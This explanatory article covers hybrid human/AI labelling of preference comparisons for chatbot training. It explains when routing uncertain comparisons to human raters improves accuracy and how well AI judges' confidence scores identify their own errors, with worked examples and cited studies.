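# Routing hard comparisons to human raters in hybrid human and AI feedback

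## What does it mean to send hard comparisons to human raters?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. People made these judgements at first, but language models now make many of them because they are faster and cost less. In some projects, a model labels most of the pairs of answers, and human raters label the pairs the model looks likely to get wrong. Routing means deciding, for each pair, whether the model or a person labels it.

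Sending hard comparisons to human raters is especially appealing when "better" means "closer to a principle that members of the public wrote". If a model misreads such a principle, it will pass the mistake on to the chatbot, and the people who voted for the principle will probably never find out. Human raters could catch some of these mistakes, but their time is expensive, and a project that can afford only a few hundred of their labels has to choose which comparisons they label.

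### How comparisons train a model

A comparison consists of a prompt and two candidate responses, and whoever labels it marks the better response. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect tens of thousands of labelled comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well.

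Many reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If the two responses have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The reward model therefore learns the overall patterns in the labels, including any recurring mistakes.

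In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took people out of one half of this process. Their team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and had a language model apply them. A model in that role is called a judge, the list of principles is a constitution, and each principle is a clause. The team first had the chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using the clauses, and trained it on the rewritten versions. They then moved on to comparisons. For each one, they gave the judge the conversation, a clause drawn at random, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is".

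A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so Bai and colleagues could take the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. For instance, probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B become a label of 0.60 for A. They trained the reward model on these fractions, called soft labels, and got much better results than with labels rounded to 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the judge was well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its probabilities implied.

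The benefit depended on the judge answering immediately. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. The team got its best results by clamping the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. Anyone using a judge's probability to flag hard comparisons would face the same problem.

The project's final dataset mixed 135,296 comparisons that people had labelled for helpfulness with 182,831 that the judge had labelled for harmlessness. No person supplied a harmlessness label for that dataset, however hard the comparison. Bai and colleagues noted in a footnote that one could mix human and AI labels for both subjects, but they didn't because they wanted to show what the judge could do alone. Routing mixes human and AI labels within a subject and adds a rule for deciding which comparisons go to a person.

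### A constitution from the public

Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their clauses in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with 1,002 adults in the United States. The team, from Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project, matched its sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. It screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, because pilot runs without the screen had produced poor data.

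The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not bring about, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution does not give a chatbot the means to report anyone.

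To choose among them, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups by their voting patterns, and two groups emerged. The score of a statement s is the product of the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s).

Multiplying the two groups' levels of support protects the smaller group, because a statement that 99% of one group and 40% of the other support scores only about 0.40, whatever the sizes of the groups. The cut-off of 0.723 was demanding. A statement with 90% and 80% support scores 0.72 and just misses it. The researchers, rather than the public, set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used and admitting the highest-scoring public ideas until they also had 95.

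After merging similar statements, the researchers had 75 clauses, which they reworded for the judge. Participants had written rules of conduct, such as "AI should be respectful". Two responses might both meet that rule or both fail it, and the judge needs a basis for choosing between them, so the rule became an instruction to choose the response that is most respectful.

The team then followed the 2022 method exactly, using the same human helpfulness labels and prompts, and trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. These results describe the finished chatbot, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it adhered to the clauses of its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate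 constitutions, still listed adherence to a specific principle as uninvestigated.

They also acknowledged that a vote on wording leaves questions open. People may agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out, and where two clauses conflict, the project left the trade-off to the model. After the participants voted on the text, the judge alone decided what it meant for each pair of responses. Sending some of those pairs to human raters would give people a part in applying the text too.

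### Public input since then

Developers still consult the public, though seldom in this form. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people's values differ and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI then had a judge rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. People agreed with the judge about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

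The participants ranked by their own preferences and had not written the Spec, so the other 20% is not simply the judge's error rate. A disagreement can mean that the judge misread the document or that the person dislikes what it requires. OpenAI acknowledged the first possibility, noting that the Spec is underspecified and that its interpretation varies with the model that does the ranking. The company also compared two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes. A researcher who read the responses noticed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference but could handle far more data. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals and deferred or rejected others after internal review.

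A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind the rankings. Participants rated and wrote criteria for a good response to each prompt, and the published set covers 986 prompts with around 15,000 criteria. The researchers used the criteria to score new responses and compared the scores with new human rankings. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring response in a pair a little over 60% of the time, while the crowd's averaged ranking favored it about 75% of the time. Even criteria written for a specific prompt predict a crowd's preferences much better than an individual's, which weakens the case for sending a hard comparison to a single rater.

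Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes. Claude uses this document to rank possible responses for training. The feedback Anthropic mentions came from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans for a separate purpose, asking about their hopes, fears and views on regulation, and found that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The public constitution that Huang and colleagues drew up therefore remains the clearest case of clauses that ordinary people wrote and a judge applied one at a time.

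### One comparison from start to finish

Under Clause 23 of that constitution, the judge should choose the response with the most "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Huang and colleagues merged three public statements to write it. One concerned questions and political disagreements, another both sides of the political spectrum, and the third all sides of a situation. The merged clause kept the broadest of these scopes. It also combined "balanced" with "objective" but doesn't specify what a judge should do when the two conflict.

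One prompt in the *CoVal* set asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Suppose a chatbot has written two responses. Response A gives equal space to the arguments for and against, and leaves the conclusion to the user. Response B also mentions both sides, but explains which arguments the results of trial schemes support and ends with a cautious conclusion. A reader who takes "all sides" to mean equal treatment will choose A, while one who thinks objectivity requires weighing the evidence will choose B and may find A evasive.

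The criteria that Hitzig and colleagues collected for this prompt conflict over whether the response should reach a conclusion. One was for arguments on both sides so that users could reach their own conclusion, another was for a response that goes through the positives and negatives and then concludes, and a third was for neutrality unless the evidence was overwhelming. Participants were describing the answer they wanted, which is slightly different from applying clause 23, but there is little reason to think its wording would have resolved the conflict.

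In a hybrid pipeline the comparison would travel as follows. The software draws clause 23 from the constitution. (Had it drawn clause 75, on respect for human autonomy, A would have had the easier case, since it leaves the user to decide.) The judge reads the prompt, the clause and both responses, and gives A a probability of 0.56. A routing rule then determines whether that label stands, and the rule can respond to several kinds of trigger:

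- Judge uncertainty: the judge's probability for its preferred response is too close to one half.
- Disagreement among judges: several models, or one model with differently worded instructions, choose different responses.
- Clause difficulty: earlier human labels show that the judge often goes wrong under this clause, so more of its comparisons go to people.

Suppose the developer accepts the judge's label only at 0.65 or above. The judge's 0.56 for A is too low, so the comparison joins the routed set, which people label. A rater reads the same clause and the same two responses and chooses B. That choice replaces the judge's label in the training data, and the reward model trains on it together with the judge's labels from the kept set. If the judge's labels are soft and the rater's are not, the rater's choice of B also moves the scores further than the judge's 0.56 for A would have.

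If the judge had given A a probability of 0.93, a rule based on uncertainty alone would have accepted the judge's label without asking the rater, even though the rater's view would not have changed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this way of combining individual labels from human and AI raters hybridisation. It differs from rater assistance, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) treats as a companion method and in which the human rater sees an AI critique while working. With assistance, a rater who reads a persuasive explanation first may simply defer to it. In the example, the rater works without seeing the judge's answer.

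How routing works is much clearer than whether a few human labels can make up for a weak judge on clauses like this one. A weak judge is one that often disagrees with the reference human label, usually because it is a small or cheap model. A project with little money is likely to have a weak judge and also a small human budget, meaning the number of comparisons that people can label. With 500 human labels for 10,000 comparisons, raters can directly correct at most 500 mistakes, and only if the routing rule finds those mistakes and the raters label them correctly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. Across 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, the hybrid methods it tested added little, on average, to the better of the two sources alone.

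Most routing experiments have covered general helpfulness, summaries or factual accuracy. A routing method that works well on summaries may do much less for clause 23, because almost anyone would agree that a summary is wrong if it misstates its source, while the choice between A and B depends on what one thinks balance is.

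## When does handing some comparisons to people raise accuracy?

Handing a comparison to a person helps if the person is more likely than the judge to pick the better response. The better response is the one that a reference label marks, such as the choice of a large panel of raters, and accuracy is the share of final labels that match the reference. The theory long predates language models. It first covered machines that could decline to answer, and only later covered who would answer instead.

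### Declining the uncertain cases

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow published the best rule for a machine that may refuse to classify a case. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty of c. If the machine gives its most likely answer a probability of p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when 1 − p is less than c and refuse when it is more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers with c = 0.2. The machine answers only if one of them has a probability above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

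The 0.65 threshold in the basic income example works the same way, with c at 0.35. The judge gave Response A 0.56, which implied a 0.44 chance of error. This is more than 0.35, so the comparison went to a rater.

Chow also described how the error rate falls as the machine refuses more cases. With two possible answers, the machine has about a 50% chance of being wrong on the most uncertain cases, so the first refusals remove about one error for every two cases refused. By the time the confidence threshold reaches 0.8, the next case refused has only a one in five chance of being an error. Refusing cases is therefore most effective at the start, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) points out, and becomes less effective as the target error rate drops.

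All of this assumes that the AI judge's probabilities are exact, but they are estimates. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data.

Selective prediction is the modern form of the idea. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described a classifier by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. If a judge labels 800 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 160 of them wrong, its coverage is 0.8 and its risk is 160/800, or 0.2. Lowering the risk usually requires reducing coverage.

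Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that a confidence score used to select cases only has to rank them correctly. Suppose a judge reports 0.99 on comparisons it gets right 80% of the time and 0.95 on those it gets right 60% of the time. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 still separates the easier comparisons from the harder ones. One of the paper's image classifiers mislabeled about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. When it labeled only the 79% it was most confident about, its error rate fell to 0.9%.

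That figure excludes the other 21%. A team building a training set usually wants a label for every comparison, so it also has to ask how good the labels on the declined cases will be.

### Deferring to someone who also makes mistakes

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed an approach they called learning to defer. They replaced the fixed penalty for refusing to predict with the expected loss of the person who takes over the case, and showed that the older approach is the special case in which this person does equally well on every case. In their example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at spotting a type without pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that type, the model should keep them, however unsure it is.

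Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises errors when handing over a case costs nothing. For a comparison x, let j(x) be the probability that the judge is right and h(x) the probability that the person is right. The comparison should go to the person when

h(x) > j(x),

and a tie can go either way. The judge's confidence is, at best, an estimate of j(x), so a rule based on it alone leaves out half of the calculation.

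The rater's accuracy matters more when the budget is small. Suppose the judge has a 55% chance of being right on a comparison about political balance, and a rater has a 58% chance. On another comparison, about whether a reply is condescending, the judge has a 70% chance and the rater 95%. If only one comparison can go to a rater, a rule that picks the one where the judge is least confident would send the first, for an expected gain of 3 percentage points, even though sending the second would gain 25.

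In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved that when people can take at most a fixed share of the cases, the best policy is to give them the cases where they are expected to improve most on the model. If the expected improvement falls to zero before that limit is reached, the model should keep the remaining cases, because handing over more would be expected to lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

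Confidence alone is still sometimes enough. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied models that pass cases to larger models. They found that a confidence rule is optimal when it ranks cases in the same order as the difference in accuracy between the first and second labellers. This happens, for example, if the second labeller is equally accurate on every case. The rule can fail if the second labeller is a specialist, if the cases differ from those the first model trained on, or if the labels are noisy.

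Noisy labels are probably the biggest worry for public principles, though Jitkrittum and colleagues did not test any such principles. When people disagree about what a clause requires, the judge may well be unsure, and a single rater may match the panel only slightly more often than chance. A confidence rule would use much of its budget on these comparisons.

The better rule is hard to apply because nobody knows h(x) in advance. A team can estimate it from earlier human labels, but raters often know things that are not in the data available to the routing software, or router. One rater may recognise a friendly-looking phrase as an insult where they live, while the router has only the text. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, showed that even the best router can then act only on how accurate people are on average, given the information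 it has. It will keep some comparisons that a particular rater would have got right, and send others for which the rater has no special knowledge. Improving the router also involves a trade-off, because the better it can predict where people are right, the closer it comes to making them unnecessary.

### How much accuracy changes

The effect of routing on a whole dataset follows from a short calculation. Let b be the share of comparisons that people label. On this routed set, the judge would have had accuracy j and people have accuracy h. On the kept set, the judge has accuracy k. Then

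accuracy with the judge alone = (1 − b)k + bj

accuracy with routing = (1 − b)k + bh

gain = b(h − j).

Routing changes overall accuracy by the share of comparisons routed multiplied by the difference between human and judge accuracy on the routed set. The judge's accuracy on the kept set cancels out because those labels do not change. Routing therefore raises accuracy if people are more accurate than the judge on the routed set and lowers it if they are less accurate there, regardless of which is more accurate across the whole dataset.

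The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* is an example of the first kind. People labelled 280 of the 1,918 sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the judge on those. The formula therefore gives a gain of 1.6 points, which matches the measured rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

A gain can also turn into a loss as the routed share grows. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) used a second model in place of the human rater. The first model scored 92.7% on 1,218 test prompts. Passing its least confident 10% to the second model gave 93.4%, though the study does not claim an improvement because it has no margin of error for the difference. Passing on 50% gave 87.7%. By the formula, the second model was about 7 points better on the least confident tenth and 10 points worse on the least confident half. The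 first model handled the extra prompts well, and the second model got many of them wrong.

The formula treats h as something a team can measure once the routed set is fixed, but it would be risky to assume that a value measured on one set holds for another. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each classified 150 galaxy images that a routing rule had passed on as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind than people who saw a more balanced mix. The likeliest explanation, from an exploratory analysis, is that a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement. A team labelling comparisons can shuffle which response appears first, so that the right answer is not usually "A". Shuffling would not help if the longer response were nearly always better and the raters noticed.

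### The ceiling on relabelling

The gain b(h − j) cannot be more than b, because h is at most 1 and j is at least 0. Routing 10% of the comparisons can therefore raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, even if the judge got every routed comparison wrong and the raters correct them all. The gain also cannot exceed the judge's original error rate, because raters can raise accuracy only by correcting the judge's mistakes.

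Suppose an AI judge is right on 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and the budget covers 100 human labels. An accuracy of 70% is realistic for an older or cheaper judge. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured accuracies between 62% and 76% for three models judging general chatbot responses and summaries, although they did not test public principles.

Suppose the judge would have been right on 50 of the 100 routed comparisons and people are right on 80. The final dataset has 700 − 50 + 80 = 730 correct labels, so accuracy rises to 73%. Other assumptions about the same 100 labels give different results:

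| How the 100 comparisons are chosen | Judge correct on them | People correct on them | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70 | 80 | 71% |
| The judge is right on half | 50 | 80 | 73% |
| The judge is right on half, perfect raters | 50 | 100 | 75% |
| The judge is wrong on all of them | 0 | 80 | 78% |
| The judge is wrong on all of them, perfect raters | 0 | 100 | 80% |
| The judge is right on half, struggling raters | 50 | 45 | 69.5% |

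In this example, better routing raises accuracy more than better raters do. With the same raters, accuracy rises 5 points when all of the comparisons sent to them, rather than half, are ones the AI got wrong. Making the raters perfect adds only 2 points.

However, routing by a well-calibrated judge's own probability cannot bring j to the bottom of its range. The judge's preferred response always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the judge will be wrong on at most about half of any large set chosen this way, and even perfect raters would bring accuracy to only about 75%. To find comparisons on which the judge is confident but wrong, the router needs other information, such as a second judge's label or a record of past mistakes under the same clause.

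The project in the previous section, with 500 human labels for 10,000 comparisons, can raise accuracy by at most 5 points. If its raters beat the judge by 30 points on the routed set, as in the 73% example, the gain is 1.5 points. To raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, people would have to label at least a fifth of the dataset, and in practice far more, because the gain per label shrinks as more comparisons are routed.

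Mistakes that the judge and the raters share lower the limit further, because handing over a comparison helps only when the judge is wrong and the person is right. In the experiment with two models, the second was right and the first wrong on 37 of the 1,218 prompts, so even a perfect router could not have raised accuracy above 95.7%.

### Gains beyond the routed comparisons

A person can sometimes provide more than a replacement label. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a model combines its own information with a fact supplied by an expert, and does better than either could alone. A rater might report that Response B misstates the results of a trial, and the judge would then weigh this with the other evidence. This would raise accuracy on the routed set, but overall accuracy would still rise by at most b, since no other labels change.

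The ceiling no longer applies once the human labels affect comparisons that no person has read. Okati and colleagues contrast handing cases to people with active learning, in which people label selected examples so that a model trained on them will do well on any case. A project can do both. If the 100 human labels show that the judge keeps preferring the longer response, a reward model trained on them might learn to discount length and could then relabel the other 900 comparisons. In the 73% example, 250 of those 900 have wrong labels. If relabelling corrected 120 of them and made 20 correct labels wrong, accuracy would reach 83%, 3 points above the most that 100 replacement labels could achieve.

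## Can a judge tell which comparisons it will get wrong?

Routing by the judge's confidence works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. This is usually true for general chatbot responses, as long as the software measures confidence well. Low confidence is a less reliable sign of error in small judges, and it doesn't help identify errors when a judge misreads a clause the same way every time.

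### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a judge's confidence is from its accuracy. The judge's labels are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct labels in each bin, weighted by the number of labels in the bin. If a judge reports 0.9 confidence on 100 comparisons and gets 70 right, and reports 0.6 on another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

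AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 1.0, confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones perfectly. At 0.5 it does so no better than chance, and below 0.5 the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Routing depends on the ranking rather than the exact scores, so a team with a fixed human budget mainly needs a high AUROC, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. A judge that is right 75% of the time and reports 0.75 on every comparison has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. The model's stated confidence in its answers had a lower ECE than its computed probabilities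 (0.146 against 0.239), but also a lower AUROC (0.497 against 0.658).

### One answer from the judge

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability the judge gave its chosen label, which comes from the same word probabilities that Bai and colleagues used for their soft labels. When Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge in their study, the AUROC was 0.642 on general chatbot responses and 0.731 on summaries. Even this judge was badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.2 on both.

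Many developers can no longer get these probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic has never released them for Claude, and Google stopped releasing them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when available, they can be useless. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked facts and returned its answers in a structured data format, as automated pipelines often require. At least 99.4% of the probabilities were above 0.999, which left a router almost no way to rank the answers.

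The alternative is to ask the judge how confident it is. Badshah and colleagues added a line to the judge's instructions requesting a score from 0.0 (a total guess) to 1.0 (absolute certainty). Across four open models and three benchmarks, the AUROC of these scores ranged from 0.450 to 0.502. Jung and colleagues got 0.550 from GPT-4-turbo on chatbot responses. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so routing by such scores would be little or no better than choosing comparisons at random.

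These were older models, and the wording of the request may matter too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test on 490 pairs in which the judge was asked for the probability that Response A was better, rather than its confidence in a choice it had already made. The average gap between these probabilities and how often A won was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for word probabilities. But in the three middle bins, the stated probabilities averaged 0.29, 0.43 and 0.69, while A won 41%, 53% and 46% of the time. A stated probability between 0.2 and 0.8 was therefore roughly equivalent to "don't know". A router could send all of those comparisons to people, but it would have little basis for choosing among them.

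### Asking the judge again

Judges often favour a response because it comes first or because it comes second. A simple check is to show the judge the same two responses again in the opposite order. The software treats the label as confident if the judge picks the same response both times, and as uncertain if the choice flips. Badshah and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.656 and 0.768 for this check. The check is limited because it only sorts comparisons into two groups and doesn't rank them within each group.

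Another option is to run the judge several times with some randomness in its word choice and count the votes. With five runs, the winning response can have three, four or five votes, which gives only three levels of confidence. In five of six tests by Badshah and colleagues, the vote share ranked errors no better than chance, even though the majority's labels were more accurate than single answers. Results also vary by model family. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) took ten samples per comparison on human preference data. Vote shares from Qwen 32B were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.065, but Llama 70B gave the same answer so consistently that its ECE was 0.223.

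Jung and colleagues proposed a method called Simulated Annotators, which varies the judge's instructions instead of its word choice. They collected a few labelled comparisons from each of several people. The judge then labels the new comparison once for each person, with that person's examples in front of it. For a comparison x, with N people and K examples from each, the confidence is

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) × Σⱼ p(y | x, the K examples from person j),

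where y is either A or B and the sum runs over the N people. If five simulated people give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.60. The judge's label is A and its confidence is 0.60.

With five people and five examples each, GPT-4-turbo's AUROC on chatbot responses rose from 0.642 to 0.723, and its ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.095. The AUROC of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 0.457 to 0.632, and its ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075. Mistral-7B's accuracy also rose, from 61.8% to 68.4%.

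It is less clear that the method simulates people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in GPT-4-turbo's examples with random ones, the AUROC on chatbot responses was still 0.705, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt. On summaries, random labels gave 0.734, barely above the 0.731 from the plain probability, while real labels gave 0.755, so participants' own views seem to have helped a little there.

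Badshah and colleagues' method, Bidirectional Preference Entropy, needs only two runs. It combines the order swap with the judge's probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to Response A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability it gives to the same response when A comes second. Then

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)].

The score s is an entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when p̄ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of about 0.693 when p̄ is one half.

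Take the two responses about a universal basic income, and let the judge give the evenly balanced Response A a probability of 0.93 when it comes first but only 0.37 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, and the score is

s = −[0.65 × (−0.431) + 0.35 × (−1.050)] = 0.280 + 0.367 ≈ 0.65.

This score is close to the maximum, so the comparison would probably go to a rater. A router that used only the first answer would have accepted the label at 0.93. By contrast, an average of 0.95 gives a score of only 0.20.

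With two possible answers, entropy ranks comparisons the same way as the distance of p̄ from one half, so any improvement in ranking comes from averaging over the two orders in which the responses are shown. The AUROC ranged from 0.685, for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, to 0.822, for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, a benchmark that mixes chat, safety, coding and reasoning. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' responses.

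| Judge | Accuracy, one order | Probability of chosen label | Stated confidence | Order swap | Bidirectional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1% | 0.709 | 0.477 | 0.695 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.9% | 0.697 | 0.476 | 0.680 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.1% | 0.732 | 0.483 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 0.735 | 0.472 | 0.720 | 0.736 |

Entropy performed best for every judge, but it improved much on plain probability only for the 14B model. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and a team with that access already has most of what the method offers. Badshah and colleagues also found that entropy ranked errors better than Simulated Annotators in all six direct tests. However, they counted the simulated annotators' votes, whereas the formula above averages probabilities, which gives a finer scale.

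### Do weak judges know less about their own errors?

On chatbot responses, GPT-4-turbo's plain probability was a better guide to its errors than Mistral-7B's, with an AUROC of 0.642 against 0.457. Mistral-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Simulated Annotators raised Mistral-7B's AUROC almost to 0.642, but GPT-4-turbo also improved and stayed ahead by 0.09. The gap in calibration closed, and Mistral-7B finished with a slightly lower ECE than GPT-4-turbo. Mistral-7B's confidence came to reflect how often it was wrong, but it was still a poorer guide to which labels were wrong.

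This hurts a project with a small budget. In the earlier example with 100 human labels, if the judge's AUROC were near 0.5, the project would get 71% accuracy, the same as with random routing, instead of 73%.

Size is only part of the explanation. Qwen2.5-14B had a higher AUROC for bidirectional entropy than Llama-3.1-70B on all three main benchmarks. Badshah and colleagues also tested Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to compare responses. Its probabilities ranked errors about as well as those of much larger general models, with AUROCs from 0.706 to 0.816. But the AUROC for its stated confidence was exactly 0.500 on every benchmark, apparently because training it to produce verdicts had left it unable to state a meaningful confidence in them.

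Task difficulty also matters. The 7B and 14B models made the most mistakes on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and their uncertainty was least useful for finding mistakes there. They were right about 60% of the time, and their entropy scores had AUROCs of only 0.583 and 0.597.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Many current judges write out their reasoning before choosing, which inflates the probability of the final label, as it did for Bai and colleagues. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) showed this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The model reasoned and answered twice, the second time with its earlier work still in view. The probability of its answer was already close to 1 after the first round. The final label mostly follows from the reasoning just before it, so a high probability is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound.

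The confidence a language model states in words can also inflate as it reasons. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) explains this with a simplified account in which the model settles on an answer at the start and each later sentence builds on it. As supporting sentences accumulate, the model's confidence rises, but the answer is no more likely to be right. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a similar pattern when Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements about the climate. Its estimates were 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens (word fragments).

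Yet *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that confidence became more accurate as reasoning went on. By removing parts of the reasoning, the researchers found that exploring alternatives and backtracking contributed most to the improvement. This fits the model above, because a judge that reconsiders its first guess has not committed to it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, also found that more reasoning generally improved calibration. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

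Hsiao tried to encourage this kind of reconsideration with a prompt. The judge reads a warning that it has been overconfident in the past, argues first for "true" and then for "false", and then decides. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked facts this way, its calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. The warning with ordinary reasoning brought a similar improvement. Arguing both sides mainly spread the scores out, which would help a router by leaving fewer ties. Models from before 2025 became less accurate under these instructions, but newer ones did not. Hsiao's judges assessed one response at a time, so the method still needs testing on comparisons.

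Radharapu and colleagues used JudgeBench to test judges that all reasoned first. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for Llama 8B, 0.58 for Llama 70B and 0.69 for Qwen 32B. A reasoning judge's confidence can therefore be a usable signal, but a team would have to check its own judge before relying on it.

### Predictors trained on past mistakes

A team with some human labels can train a second, much smaller model to predict when the judge will be wrong. Radharapu and colleagues trained one on the judge's hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. On human preferences, the predictor's ECE for Llama 70B was 0.047, compared with 0.121 for stated confidence. On JudgeBench, which was not in the training data, the same approach improved calibration but barely improved the ranking, with an AUROC for Llama 70B of 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence.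 The method requires access to the judge's internals, and the predictor may need retraining if the judge changes.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) predicted a judge's errors from its outputs alone. Their judges decided whether posts and videos broke a content moderation policy. Besides "yes" and "no", a judge could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy's definition was inconclusive. The predictor combined these two flags with the judge's probabilities and stated confidence.

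With GPT-4o-mini judging text, the predictor raised the AUROC from 0.836 for the best single signal to 0.935. The number of cases sent to people fell from 331 to 148, and the estimated cost of reviews and missed errors fell from $132 to $38. Accepting every label without review would have cost $127, slightly less than routing by the best single signal. But GPT-4o's AUROC barely changed, from 0.905 to 0.906. On videos, the predictor ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors worse than the model's plain probability did, with an AUROC of 0.683 against 0.752.

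Training the predictor took about 3,500 labelled examples for text and 800 for video. A project with 500 human labels in total would have to use all of them to train a predictor this way. The flag for an inconclusive definition is easier to adopt. A judge applying clause 23 ("balanced and objective information") could use it to report that the wording does not settle the comparison, but only when the judge detects the problem.

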